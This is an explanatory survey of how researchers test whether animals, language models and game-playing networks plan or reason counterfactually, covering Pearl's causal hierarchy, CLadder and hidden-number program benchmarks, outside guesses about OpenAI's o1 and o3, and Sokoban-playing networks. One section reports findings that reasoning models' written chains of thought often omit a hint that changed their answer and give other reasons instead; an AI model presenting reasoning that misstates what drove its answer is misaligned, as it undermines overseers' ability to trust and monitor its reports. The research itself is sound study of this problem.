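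Other recordings give less support to the idea that rats plan. Anna Gillespie and colleagues (2021) found that the places represented shortly before a choice did not predict the choice. The activity more often represented places where the rat had found reward earlier or had not been for some time, which fits storing memories better than choosing a route. Abraham Vollan and colleagues report in *Left–right-alternating theta sweeps in entorhinal–hippocampal maps of space* (2025) that activity sweeps outwards from the rat's position to the left and right in turn, even when there is no fork ahead. Some sweeps extended into places that the rat had never visited and could not reach. So activity that alternates between the two arms of a maze may not mean that the rat is comparing them.

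It is harder to show that this activity drives choice. Shantanu Jadhav and colleagues (2012) electrically interrupted the brief bursts in which much of the replay occurs, and the rats became worse at a task that required them to alternate between the arms of a maze. But the interruption removed everything in each burst, so the rats may have lost a memory of where they had just been rather than a comparison of where to go. In 2025 Michael Coulter and colleagues rewarded rats for representing a chosen distant place. The rats learned to do it without going there, so representing a place is not enough to send a rat towards it. A more direct test would replace one represented path with another and check whether the rat's choice changes to match, as Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues did with the plans in a network that plays Sokoban.

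## Tests that ask counterfactual questions

An observer can ask a person or a language model what would have happened if something had been different, whereas a rat can show what it knows only by acting. Some questions phrased as counterfactuals require much less reasoning than others, so answering them correctly is weaker evidence of counterfactual reasoning.

### Pearl's three levels

The computer scientist Judea Pearl (2018) sorts causal questions into three levels. Association concerns what we can infer about one fact from another by observation alone. Intervention concerns what would happen if someone acted. The counterfactual level concerns what would have happened under a different action, given what actually happened. The poker player asked a counterfactual question after she had folded and seen her opponent's cards.

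*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) uses an invented drug trial to show how much answers at the three levels can differ. Some patients have a natural resistance to a disease. The drug saves all the resistant patients and none of the others. Resistant patients usually have high blood pressure, and doctors give the drug mostly to patients with high blood pressure.

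| Level | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Association | What share survived among patients who took the drug, and among those who didn't? | 74% and 32% |
| Intervention | What share would survive if everyone took it, and if nobody did? | 25% and 40% |
| Counterfactual | Of the patients who went without it and died, what share would it have saved? | 2% |

The drug looks good in the survival records because doctors give it mainly to resistant patients. Giving it to everyone would be a disaster.

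All three answers follow from a structural causal model, which has an equation for each variable and a probability distribution over background conditions that the equations don't explain. Pearl's procedure for a counterfactual question has three steps:

1. Abduction. Infer the background conditions from what happened.
2. Action. Set the condition in question to its new value and leave the other equations alone.
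3. Prediction. Recompute the outcome.

Among the patients who died without the drug, only about 2 per cent were resistant (abduction). We now imagine that they all took the drug (action). It saves only resistant patients, so about 2 per cent would have survived (prediction). When the evidence leaves several background conditions u possible, the procedure weights each by its probability:

P(Y would have been y | evidence) = Σ P(u | evidence) × [the changed model gives y under u].

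The bracket is 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise. *Counterfactual Self-Evolving Agents for Evidence-Grounded Reasoning* (2026) formally states that the background conditions must be the same in the actual and the imagined case. A forecast for a new patient would skip abduction and use the original distribution.

### Two models that no experiment can separate

A hypothetical box has a switch X and a lamp Y. Before each trial, a hidden fair coin U inside the box lands 0 or 1. In model A, Y equals U, so the switch does nothing. In model B, Y is X exclusive-or U, so the lamp matches the coin when the switch is down (X = 0) and shows the opposite when the switch is up (X = 1).

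| Coin | Model A, switch down | Model A, switch up | Model B, switch down | Model B, switch up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | off | off | off | on |
| 1 | on | on | on | off |

In both models, the lamp comes on half the time, whatever the position of the switch, so an experimenter would get the same frequencies from either, even after a million trials.

Suppose that on one trial the switch was down and the lamp stayed off. The coin must have landed 0 under both models. If the switch had been up, the lamp would have stayed off in model A and come on in model B. Flipping the switch afterwards can't show which model is right, because the next trial has a new coin toss.

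Bareinboim and colleagues describe two equivalent models of a patient who took a treatment and died. In both models, a randomised trial would find that the treatment makes no difference to survival. But in one model the patient would have died anyway, and in the other the treatment killed him.

Their causal hierarchy theorem shows that such cases are normal. For almost every structural causal model, some other model gives the same results in every experiment on the observed variables but a different answer to some counterfactual question. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception. In the same sense, associations almost never determine the results of all experiments. The exceptions can include models in which the observed causes fully determine the outcome.

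Experiments can still narrow the range of possible answers to a counterfactual question. Suppose a treatment raises survival from 10 to 90 per cent in a randomised trial. At least 80 per cent of patients must be people who would live with the treatment and die without it. Since 90 per cent die without it, an untreated patient who died would have had at least an 80/90, or 89 per cent, chance of surviving with it. For the lamp, the same reasoning gives a range from 0 to 100 per cent.

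Inspecting the mechanism is enough to tell model A from model B. The survey *World Models* (2026) applies this point to learned world models, which need the right causal structure as well as accurate predictions to give reliable counterfactuals.

### Why the system rejected a move

An observer who explains a system's choice by its planning makes a counterfactual claim. "It rejected that move because it foresaw a loss" implies that the system would have played the move if it had not predicted the loss. The prediction is inside the system, so an observer with black-box access can't change it directly.

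Suppose two chess programs are deciding whether to capture a knight, in positions where the capture loses material exactly when the knight is defended. Both programs predict whether the capture will lose material. Program P captures unless it predicts a loss. Program D ignores its prediction and captures unless the knight is defended.

Both programs capture if the observer removes the defender and decline if the observer puts it back. They make the same choice in every position of this kind, because any change to the board that changes the prediction also changes whether the knight has a defender. To tell the programs apart, someone has to leave the defender on the board and set the prediction to "no loss". Only program P would then capture.

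This obstacle is less severe than the one in the lamp example. An experiment could settle the matter, but it would require changing something inside the program. Unlike a doctor whose patient has died, a researcher with access to the program can restore the same position and random numbers and run the program again with only the prediction changed.

Black-box access is enough for some counterfactuals about the system's situation. An observer can reset a deterministic program and run it without the defender to see what it would have played. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so a second run mixes the effect of the new situation with that of a new random draw. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) handles this with Pearl's three steps. The method infers the randomness behind the general meaning of an agent's action, rather than its exact words,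 and carries it over to a different situation. It estimates the agent's behaviour from repeated samples, which reveal only frequencies, so the answer must depend partly on an assumption about how the randomness enters, as it did with the lamp. The method also changes only the agent's situation, not a prediction inside the agent.

### Altered tasks

The observer can also test whether the system itself can answer counterfactual questions. A language model might get one right by reasoning through it, but it might also have memorised the example, learned a formula for questions of that type, or picked up the answer from clues in the wording.

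In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tried to separate reasoning from memory by changing the rules of 11 familiar tasks. For example, they asked GPT-4 to add two-digit numbers in base 9, where the number after 8 is written "10". With a prompt to think step by step, GPT-4 got 98.2 per cent right in base 10 and 38.6 per cent in base 9. It also judged whether short chess openings were legal. Its accuracy was 87.8 per cent under the usual rules and 53.6 per cent when the knights and bishops had swapped starting places. Guessing would have given 50 per cent.

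A model might fail such a test because it misunderstood the new rule, so Wu and colleagues added easy comprehension checks. GPT-4 correctly named the next number in base 9 in 90 per cent of cases, and it always gave the correct starting positions of the swapped pieces. Misunderstanding therefore explains little of the drop. Sixteen worked examples raised its score on the base-9 task to 88.4 per cent, which suggests that GPT-4 already had much of the ability but didn't show it without examples.

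Altering a familiar task makes it hard for a model to succeed by recalling the usual answers, but the model could still translate the altered task back into the familiar one. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that in a logic puzzle that replaces "dogs" with "headphones", for instance, a model could swap the word back and recall the original solution. They also found that GPT-4 did better at arithmetic in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, so familiarity still mattered.

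None of these tasks requires Pearl's first step, because the prompt states the altered condition and nothing is hidden. *Executable Counterfactuals* (Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues, 2025) makes this criticism of Wu and colleagues' study and many others. By Pearl's classification, the altered tasks test intervention.

### CLadder and its shortcuts

CLadder, a test that Zhijing Jin and colleagues released in 2023, covers all three levels. It has 10,000 yes-or-no questions, and a program calculates the answers from causal models (*Causality for Natural Language Processing*, 2025). Text templates turn each causal model and question into an English story. According to *RE-IMAGINE* (2025), a language model has to recover the causal structure from the story before it can apply the right calculation. To control for familiar content, Jin and colleagues replaced the nouns with nonsense words, and performance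 hardly changed.

Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, generated 9,866 questions with the same program and tested newer models on them. For comparison, they trained a random forest, a simple statistical classifier, on surface features such as question length, certain words and the first two probabilities. The classifier could not work through a causal model.

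| | All questions | Deterministic counterfactuals | Collider bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 86.8% | 48.6% | 100% |
| GPT-4 | 71.0% | 67.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.4% | 72.2% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning | 93.5% | 93.4% | 69.7% |
| GPT-5.5 with reasoning | 94.7% | 94.0% | 94.5% |

Given the classifier's overall score, 87 per cent on CLadder is not by itself evidence of causal reasoning. Many questions about the effect of a treatment, for example, can be answered by checking which of two probabilities is larger and whether the question says "increase" or "decrease". The collider questions are easier still, because the right answer is always "no" if the question asks whether one thing affects another and "yes" if it asks whether it does not.

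Clarke and colleagues think that commercial models probably learned such patterns from copies of CLadder in their training data. The four small open models that they trained learned the patterns quickly, and all scored above 80 per cent after 2,000 training examples. But the researchers have no direct evidence of what was in the commercial models' training data. The collider scores count somewhat against their explanation, since a model that had learned the generator's patterns should do best on these questions, and GPT-5.6 Sol got 30 per cent of them wrong with reasoning switched on.

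They also removed information needed for a proper calculation. Deleting the background conditions and the causal structure lowered the accuracy of five leading models by 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. Deleting some or all of the probabilities lowered accuracy further, but it stayed 11 to 21 points above chance. So the models can often guess the answer without the information, though this doesn't show that they guess when they have it.

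A test of single words gives stronger evidence that the model used, GPT-5.2, does not reliably carry out the calculation. In one question, removing "hard" from "hard-working" changed its answers over 100 runs from always right to almost always wrong. On a nearly identical question with different variable names, it was right only 8 per cent of the time. However, GPT-5.2 scored 74.9 per cent on this type of question without reasoning and 99.1 per cent with it, so the result may not hold with reasoning.

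The deterministic counterfactuals are the best evidence in the table that the reasoning models use more than surface cues. The random forest scored at chance on them, as did a version that used a numerical summary of the whole text, while the two reasoning models got about 94 per cent right. This rules out the obvious cues as an explanation, but not memorised examples. Clarke and colleagues wanted 1,200 questions of each type, but the generator could produce only 960 different deterministic counterfactuals, so the public CLadder data, with more than 41,000 questions, may well contain many of the same ones.

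The last test by Clarke and colleagues points the other way, but it is hard to interpret. On CounterBench, another set of counterfactual questions, every commercial model scored between 48.6 and 52.2 per cent, even with reasoning, while the random forest scored 79.1 per cent. According to Vashishtha and colleagues, CounterBench questions give full information and need only forward reasoning, so it would be surprising if GPT-5.5 could do none of that. The one-word prompt that Clarke and colleagues used for these models may have caused some of the failures.

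### Programs with a hidden number

Vashishtha and colleagues built a test that does require abduction. The language model sees a short computer program with an input x and a hidden number r. One of their programs follows these rules, with r a whole number from 2 to 8:

- If x is 15 or less, return r − x.
- If x is more than 15 and r is less than 5, return x + r.
- If x is more than 15 and r is 5 or more, return r × x.

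Suppose the program received x = 10 and returned −4. What would it have returned for x = 20, with the same r? An output of −4 means r was 6, so the answer is 6 × 20 = 120. Without the observed output, the answer could have been any of seven numbers. In many test questions, several values of r fit the observation, and the model has to give every possible answer.

Each question has a control version that reveals r, so that the model only has to run the program. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o4-mini were nearly perfect on the controls. Their scores were lower when r was hidden, as these percentages of completely correct answers show:

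| Type of program | GPT-4o | Claude 4 Sonnet | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, with if-else rules | 25.6% | 60.6% | 76.2% |
| Longer, with if-else rules | 32.9% | 59.0% | 90.2% |
| Three hidden numbers | 41.7% | 58.8% | 42.3% |
| While-loops | 4.4% | 46.9% | 74.4% |

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do much better. The design is still useful because it deals with the rival explanations better than CLadder does. The programs are newly generated, so the models are unlikely to have memorised them. The answers are numbers, so a model can't guess them from the wording as it can with yes-or-no answers. The control also shows that the models could follow the code.

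A learned formula is harder to rule out, as Vashishtha and colleagues found when they trained small models on the short if-else programs. They trained one version of a 7-billion-parameter model on worked solutions from a stronger model. Its score on those programs rose from 13.9 to 59.0 per cent, but its score on while-loops fell from 3.3 to 2.1 per cent. An observer who tested it only on short if-else programs would have greatly overestimated what it had learned. Another version, trained by trial and error with a reward for correct final answers, scored 67.8 per cent on the short programs but still only 8.1 per cent on while-loops.

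Typical failures in the models' written solutions included assuming an arbitrary value for r and splitting the problem into needless cases. Other solutions tried every possible value, which Vashishtha and colleagues also count as a failure. That seems harsh, because r has only seven possible values and trying each one is a sound way to infer it. Trying every value is also the method that most resembles a search, if the written steps reflect the computation that produced the answer.

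### Right answers without simulation

A system can give the right counterfactual answer without carrying out Pearl's steps. Suppose y = 2x + u, where u is hidden, and x = 3 gave y = 7. To find what y would have been for x = 5, Pearl's procedure is to solve for u, which is 1, and then compute 2 × 5 + 1 = 11. A system could instead add twice the change in x to the old y, which gives 7 + 4 = 11. This formula is right for every value of u and doesn't require finding u. For Model B of the lamp, an even shorter rule is enough, which is that the lamp changes if the switch changes.

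*Counterfactual reasoning* (2025), a study of language models on artificial data, holds that accurate prediction in this kind of task requires inferring the hidden noise, u. The answer must reflect u, but the system doesn't have to infer u as a separate step, because the old value of y already includes its effect.

If a system correctly answered questions about newly generated causal models with many different structures, and classifiers based on surface features failed, no single formula of this kind could account for its answers. The answers would show that the system combines the equations and the evidence correctly, and the most natural explanation would be that it carries out something like Pearl's three steps. This would be a substantial finding about the function the system computes.

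Answering counterfactual questions requires less than planning does. The question names the alternative, so the system only has to work out one outcome, not find other options, compare them and choose. The prompt also supplies the causal model, whereas the agents in Richens and colleagues' theorem must have one encoded in their policy. A language model could therefore do very well on these tests and still choose its own actions by habit. Failure is also poor evidence against planning. AlphaZero searches before every move but could not answer any of these questions, because it takes only board positions as input.

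## Guessing the method of a deployed system: the case of OpenAI's o1

DeepMind published AlphaZero's algorithm, so anyone can look up whether it searches. Companies that sell language models usually disclose much less, so outsiders have to guess how a model works from its behaviour, its price and what the company says about it. Many people tried this with o1, which OpenAI announced on 12 September 2024.

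OpenAI's o1 writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before it answers, it works through the problem in a text called a chain of thought. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) includes a graph in which o1's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high-school students, rises as the model uses more computation to answer. The graph made people suspect that o1 was searching, because AlphaZero, which uses tree search, also plays better with more time.

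OpenAI hid o1's chain of thought, so customers couldn't read it to determine which method the system used. Willison (2024) explained in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* that customers paid for the hidden tokens but saw at most a summary of them. They could also measure the delay, which ran from a few seconds to several minutes.

### One graph, two explanations

Nathan Lambert, who trains language models and writes the newsletter Interconnects, initially guessed in *Reverse engineering OpenAI's o1* that o1 wrote several candidates for each step of its reasoning, rated them and continued from the best. This would be a search one step deep. OpenAI would fix the number of candidates for customers but could raise it in its own tests to produce the graph.

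The price seemed to support Lambert's view. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for a model that he believed was no larger than GPT-4o, its standard model at the time, so he supposed that the price covered extra computation used to generate hidden candidates. He also pointed to the few chains of thought that OpenAI had published, in which o1 rechecked its own steps and changed direction, whereas earlier language models tended to stick with their mistakes.

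By 4 December 2024, Lambert had changed his mind. In *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP*, he argued that o1 simply writes one long chain. Any searching happened during training, through reinforcement learning, which tries many outputs and strengthens whatever earned a reward. He then showed how OpenAI could have drawn the same graph without a search:

1. Give the model each exam question many times and let it write as much as it likes.
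2. Sort the answers into groups by the number of tokens used.
3. Plot the accuracy of each group against its length.

Lambert adds that every question needs enough answers in each group. An invented example with two questions, each asked 100 times, shows why:

| | Short answers | Correct | Long answers | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question | 80 | 90% | 20 | 95% |
| Hard question | 20 | 20% | 80 | 40% |

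If we pool the answers to both questions, accuracy falls from 76 per cent for short answers to 51 per cent for long ones, because most of the long answers are to the hard question. If we give the two questions equal weight, accuracy instead rises with length, from 55 to 67.5 per cent, even though nobody told the model how long to think.

The curve would not rise for a model that rambles when it can't solve a problem, because its longer answers would be less accurate, even on the same question. So Lambert's recipe shows that the graph is compatible with a single chain, but not that OpenAI made it this way. OpenAI mentions testing o1 at its "maximal test-time compute setting", which counts against the recipe because it suggests that there was something to adjust. But the setting need not have controlled a search. As Lambert notes, it could have been an instruction about how much to write.

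### Rush and Ritter's four candidates

*Speculations on Test-Time Scaling*, a set of lecture slides by Rush and Ritter, gives the most systematic list of possible methods. The slides had helped to change Lambert's mind.

| Candidate | Method | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and check | Sample many chains and train on those that reach the right answer | Simple, with good earlier results | No evidence that it teaches a model to correct itself or plan |
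| Process rewards | Rate individual steps and use the ratings to guide the model | Ratings of steps had helped before | Perhaps not enough for planning |
| AlphaZero-style search | Search over reasoning steps and train on the results | A major success in games | Costly, complex and at odds with OpenAI's comments |
| Learning to correct | Train on chains that go wrong and then recover | Teaches correction and leaves a single model | Complex, with little evidence |

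MCTS can work on text if each move is a step of reasoning. In the version that Rush and Ritter describe, the program samples about five possible next steps for an unfinished chain, picks one at random and lets the model finish the solution in place of a random play-out. To decide which step z to explore next, it uses

w(z)/N(z) + α√(ln N(parent)/N(z)),

where N counts visits, w counts successes (right answers) and α sets the weight of exploration. Suppose α is 1 and a parent has 12 visits. A step with six successes in ten visits scores 1.10, and a step with one success in two visits scores 1.61, so the program explores the less-visited step. If o1 did this, its visit counts would leave no usable trace in its answers, because customers see neither the candidate steps nor their probabilities.

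The candidate methods would lead to somewhat different text. A model that had learned to rate its own steps as it wrote would probably make remarks such as "Is that a good explanation? Hmm", which appears in one of o1's published chains. A model that had learned to correct itself would write "Wait" and try something else, which o1 also did. Guess and check would produce such remarks only if chains containing them tended to succeed.

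A tree search run by an outside program should, if anything, show less backtracking in its output than a single chain of reasoning, because the program can discard bad branches and return only the one it keeps. The changes of direction that Lambert first took as a sign of search therefore fit a single chain at least as well.

All four candidates are mainly ways of training a model, and Rush and Ritter assumed that the deployed system was a single model writing one coherent chain of thought. They use a method called stream of search to illustrate how such a chain could contain a search. Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues, who developed the method, write out everything a tree search tried, including the dead ends, as a single text and train a model on it. The model learns to propose options, reject some and return to others without a separate program to keep track of the tree.

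o1 could therefore be planning even if it doesn't use MCTS. If it compares possible approaches in its text and the comparison determines which one it follows, it is planning in the strict sense, and even searching.

### Statements by OpenAI's staff

The day after o1's release, the software engineer Tibor Blaho summarised a question-and-answer session with the o1 team. By his account, the team said that o1 is a model trained to write long chains of thought before answering, not a "system". In a thread that December, quoted in *o3 oh my*, Nat McAleese of OpenAI wrote that o1 is "just" a language model trained with reinforcement learning. OpenAI (2024) gives much the same account in its system card for o1, a document on the model's safety testing.

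Noam Brown, who had built poker programs before joining OpenAI, described MCTS in a podcast interview (Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*) as a form of reasoning that suited Go but not poker. He contrasted it with o1's more general way of thinking for longer. The team had discussed how to make a model backtrack, but when they let it think for longer as a baseline, it began to backtrack without further help.

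These statements are better evidence than anything customers could measure. They come from people who knew the answer, they are consistent with one another, and many colleagues would have noticed a false one. OpenAI had a commercial reason to keep its methods secret, but a company protecting a secret has more reason to say little than to repeat a specific false claim.

Even so, a statement that o1 is a model does not settle how other programs use it. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74 per cent of AIME problems with one answer each, 83 per cent when it took the most common of 64 answers, and 93 per cent when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 answers. For a programming competition, it described a "system" that sampled many candidate programs and used tests and a scoring function to choose 50 to submit. This system scored 213 points, compared with 156 when the submissions were chosen at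 random. The same model can therefore write a single chain of thought for one user and, elsewhere, be part of a search over finished answers.

### The thousand samples of o3

OpenAI previewed a successor, o3, on 20 December 2024. It did very well on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver has to find the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. François Chollet, who created the puzzles, discussed the result in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024).

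Chollet wrote that outsiders could "only speculate" about how o3 worked. He then suggested that it searched over possible chains of thought, perhaps much as AlphaZero searches over moves, with another model evaluating them. Later in the same post he attributed the enormous cost of each puzzle, without hedging, to the number of paths the search had to explore. Willison repeated this explanation and compared the search to a brute-force chess computer.

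Other outsiders disagreed. In the reactions collected in *o3 oh my*, Amjad Masad thought o3 might use AlphaZero-style search, the commentator Davidad said nobody knew, and another commentator, Teortaxes, was fairly sure that only the training data had changed since o1.

The token counts that ARC Prize published are more informative than any of these guesses. OpenAI had asked for tests with two numbers of samples. These are the results for 100 unpublished puzzles, with the last column worked out from the totals:

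| Samples per puzzle | Score | Minutes per puzzle | Tokens per puzzle | Tokens per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 75.7% | 1.3 | 335,000 | 56,000 |
| 1,024 | 87.5% | 13.8 | 57 million | 56,000 |

A single chain of 57 million tokens would be far too long for the model, but 1,024 chains of about 56,000 tokens each would give the same total, and that is a plausible length for a chain. In *OpenAI's o3* (2024), Lambert estimated a similar total from the cost and understood why it had led people to imagine a new kind of search. He thought o3 had probably produced separate chains and taken the most common answer.

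The equal lengths in the last column support him. Separate chains should use tokens in proportion to their number, whereas a single large search that dropped weak branches early would not necessarily do so. The evidence is imperfect, because on 400 public puzzles the lengths differed, at about 46,000 and 23,000 tokens. Equal lengths also don't show what happened within a sample, which could itself have been a small search.

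ARC Prize later calculated the cost of $4,560 per puzzle by multiplying the number of tokens by another OpenAI model's per-token price, so the cost gives no information beyond the token count.

The times are harder to interpret. At the larger setting, o3 produced 69,000 tokens a second, so much of the work must have run in parallel. Even at the smaller setting, writing 56,000 tokens in 1.3 minutes means about 700 a second for each chain, which is very fast. OpenAI may have used unusually fast hardware, each sample may have contained parallel work, or ARC Prize may have averaged the time over puzzles that ran simultaneously.

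A commenter on *o3*, a forum post about the announcement, made an easy mistake in arguing from these figures that o3 "definitely generates that tree", because a single chain could not have used so much computation. The commenter corrected this after hearing rumours that o3 had taken a majority vote over a thousand separate chains. The evidence showed that there was more than one chain, but not that the chains formed a tree.

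In a thread that amounts to an indirect reply to Chollet, McAleese attributes o3's strength to more reinforcement learning and doesn't mention a search. Lambert reports similar comments from other employees, and in ChinaTalk's *The AI Attention War* he says reinforcement-learning computation increased about tenfold. In April 2025 OpenAI confirmed that the o3 it released was not the version ARC Prize had tested, so experiments on the product can't establish how the tested version worked.

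### What DeepSeek's R1 settled

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that also writes long chains of thought, along with its weights and a report on its training, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The report describes a first version called R1-Zero. DeepSeek gave it no worked solutions to imitate and rewarded it only for correct final answers and for keeping to a required format. During training, its accuracy on AIME with a single answer per problem rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent, its chains grew longer, and it began to stop and re-examine its own steps.

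DeepSeek also tried MCTS and gave up on it. The researchers divided solutions into steps, used a value network to guide a search over them, and trained both the language model and the value network on the results. Text allows far more continuations than chess allows moves, so they limited the number of continuations from each step, but the search then tended to get stuck on mediocre solutions. They also found it hard to train a value network that could judge unfinished reasoning, and a poor one misdirects the search at every step. They concluded that MCTS could still help a model answer questions if it had a good value network, but they could not use it to keep improving the model.

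R1 removes the main argument for thinking that o1 must search, because it shows that a model can learn to backtrack, and become much more accurate as its chains grow, without tree search in training or use. R1-Zero was also trained by a method fairly close to guess and check, so it provides the evidence of self-correction that Rush and Ritter had found missing.

The simple method that OpenAI's staff described was sufficient for R1, which makes their account of o1 easier to believe but doesn't prove it. DeepSeek's trouble with MCTS is weaker evidence, because OpenAI might have made it work.

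### What time, price and tokens can show

The same clues are available for most products. If everything else about the product stayed fixed, each method would leave a somewhat different pattern:

| Method | Response time | Tokens generated | Repeated runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chain | Grows with the length of the chain | Limited by the longest text the model can handle | Vary with the luck of each chain |
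| Many chains, then a vote or a choice | About that of the slowest chain, if they run together | Grow in proportion to the number of chains | Usually more consistent |
| Tree search | Includes waiting for ratings before the next steps | Depend on the branching, with shared openings written once | More consistent if the ratings are good |

Voting can greatly change the results of repeated runs. Suppose each chain has a 60 per cent chance of reaching the right answer, and all the others reach the same wrong one. A product that writes one chain is right 60 times in 100, while one that takes the majority answer from 65 chains is right about 95 times. If the chance per chain were 40 per cent, the vote would give the same wrong answer about 95 times in 100. OpenAI's figures for o1 include a mild case of this, in which voting over 64 answers lowered the score on biology questions from 69.2 to 68.4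 per cent.

Consistent answers are poor evidence of voting, though, because a better model that writes one chain of thought can be just as consistent. The other clues have similar problems. Providers process requests from many customers together, so a delay may reflect how busy the servers are. A product may also send easy questions to one model and hard ones to another, as OpenAI's GPT-5 did at its launch in August 2025. An observer who compares response times might then be comparing two models, neither of which searches.

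The most informative measure is the number of tokens produced per second, but hidden tokens make it difficult to use. If a product generates tokens much faster than the model could write them in one chain, it must be running some of the work in parallel. But customers see only the number of tokens they are billed for. A provider could run ten chains and bill for the tokens in one, with or without raising the price per token to cover the others. Price also depends on the size of the model and the provider's profit margin, and Lambert eventually attributed much of o3's cost to a larger underlying model.

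A very high token count can rule out one uninterrupted chain, as it did for o3. But some products now summarise their earlier work and continue from the summary, so they can work past the model's limit without running two chains at once.

### Whether the written reasoning can be trusted

Customers couldn't avoid these problems by reading o1's chain of thought, because they saw only a summary written by a model. According to Blaho, the o1 team said they couldn't guarantee that the summary was faithful to the actual reasoning. Even the full text may not match the computation that produced the answer. OpenAI described the hidden chain as a way to read the model's mind, provided that the chain was faithful and legible.

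Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this condition in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint pointing to one answer, and looked at cases where the hint had changed the model's choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25 per cent of these cases and R1 in 39 per cent. In the rest, the text presented different reasoning for the answer.

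A model can follow a simple hint without writing anything down, so such hints may be an unusually hard test of whether a model's text shows what it used to reach its answer. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, used more complicated hints in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). When the models had to work out in writing what a hint meant, their text nearly always showed that they were using it.

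Whether a model's written steps are part of its computation matters for claims about search. If a model lists three ways to answer an easy question and picks one, it may have chosen the answer before writing the list. It might also compare options inside a single forward pass and write down only the one it chose. On a long mathematical problem that the model solves much better with the text than without it, the written steps are more likely to be part of the computation.

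With R1, a researcher can test this directly. Suppose the model's reasoning text describes two methods and includes a remark that one "leads to a contradiction". The researcher changes this remark to say that the method works, then lets the model continue. If the model then uses that method, the written evaluation was guiding its choice. Outsiders can't run this test on o1 because they can't see or edit its reasoning text.

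### Products that explore several lines

Developers have since become more open about running several lines of reasoning at once. In 2025 Google described the Deep Think mode of its Gemini models as generating many ideas in parallel, then revising or combining them. OpenAI said that GPT-5 pro used parallel computation while answering, and xAI said that Grok 4 Heavy ran several agents that compared their work. These statements rule out a single uninterrupted chain in those modes. But the companies didn't explain in these statements how each system selects which lines to pursue, so the statements can't be used to distinguish a vote from a tree search.

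Some researchers publish tree searches over the outputs of language models. One such search, AB-MCTS, which appears in the notes *03 State of the art*, extends repeated sampling. After each attempt, it uses feedback, such as the result of running a program, to choose between asking the model for a fresh answer and improving an existing one. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) call the defining theme of the 2025 competition the refinement loop, in which a system repeatedly revises its solution to each puzzle.

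In a set-up like AB-MCTS, the language model may write only single chains while the program around it runs a tree search. McAleese's description of o1 would then be true of the model, and Chollet's guess about o3 true of the whole system.

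## Two game-playing networks examined from outside and inside

Outsiders can't check their guesses about o1 against its activations, because OpenAI keeps its weights secret. But for two game-playing networks, researchers have both observed behaviour that suggests planning and run experiments on the networks' internals. One network plays Sokoban, in which the player must push boxes onto target squares and cannot pull them. The other is Leela's chess network without its tree search. Neither uses a separate search program, so any planning must happen inside the network.

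### A Sokoban player that behaves like a planner

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues trained a network on Sokoban by model-free reinforcement learning, with no planning procedure. Their network, DRC(3,3), has three layers and runs through them three times before each move. Its memory carries over from one move to the next, so it can continue an unfinished computation.

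Guez and colleagues took what they called a "behaviourist approach" to planning. They asked whether a definition should exclude a network that had learned to imitate a planner almost perfectly. They tested behaviour rather than looking inside the network, checking for three properties that a planner ought to have: it should cope with new situations, learn from little data and make good use of extra time.

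The network did well at all three. This is how it compared with some of its rivals on new levels:

| Network | Built-in planning structure | Solved after 20 million training steps | Solved after 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | None | 80% | 99% |
| ResNet (deep, no memory) | None | 14% | 96% |
| Plain convolutional network | None | 25% | 92% |
| I2A | Simulates futures | 21% | 84% |
| ATreeC | Represents a search tree | 1% | 57% |

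DRC(3,3) was trained on levels with four boxes, but its success rate fell by only 3.5 per cent on levels with seven. When Guez and colleagues made it wait for up to ten steps at the start of a level, it solved about 5 per cent more of the medium-difficulty levels. Taufeeque and colleagues, who trained a network of the same design, found a gain of 4.7 per cent from six extra steps.

Each of these results has a possible explanation that doesn't involve planning. The network applies the same small calculation at every square, so a rule it learns in one corner works everywhere on the board. This would help it solve new levels and learn from fewer training levels. The extra steps may help because most of the network's connections pass information only between nearby squares, so more steps give information time to cross the board. For example, a network that spread a signal outwards from corners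 where boxes get stuck would need several steps to cover the board. Having those steps would improve its play even if it didn't represent any future moves.

High scores are no better as evidence of planning. Ranking the networks by their scores in the table would make ATreeC seem the least likely to plan, although its designers built it to represent a search tree.

### Walking in circles

Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that their network sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box. This looks like a waste, because every step costs a small penalty. They recorded 13,702 circles on medium-difficulty levels, most of which began within the first five steps, and suspected that the network was gaining time before it made a push that it couldn't undo. They tested this in several ways:

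- They made the network wait for six steps at the start of each level. About three quarters of the early circles disappeared.
- Whenever the network was about to walk in a circle, they made it stand still for the same number of steps instead. In at least 60 per cent of levels, it then made the same moves for the next 30 steps or more as it would have made after the circle.
- They trained new versions that could choose to stand still at a lower cost than moving. These versions stood still more often, while the total time they spent standing or circling stayed roughly the same.

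These experiments are good evidence that most circles give the network time to compute. They require control over when the agent may move and, for the last one, over its training, but no access to activations. However, they don't show what the network is computing. A network that spread warnings across the board might also learn to walk in circles to gain time to compute.

The network also walks in circles when a level has become unsolvable, and it continues until time runs out. An observer who took every circle as a sign of planning would wrongly infer a great deal of planning in these levels.

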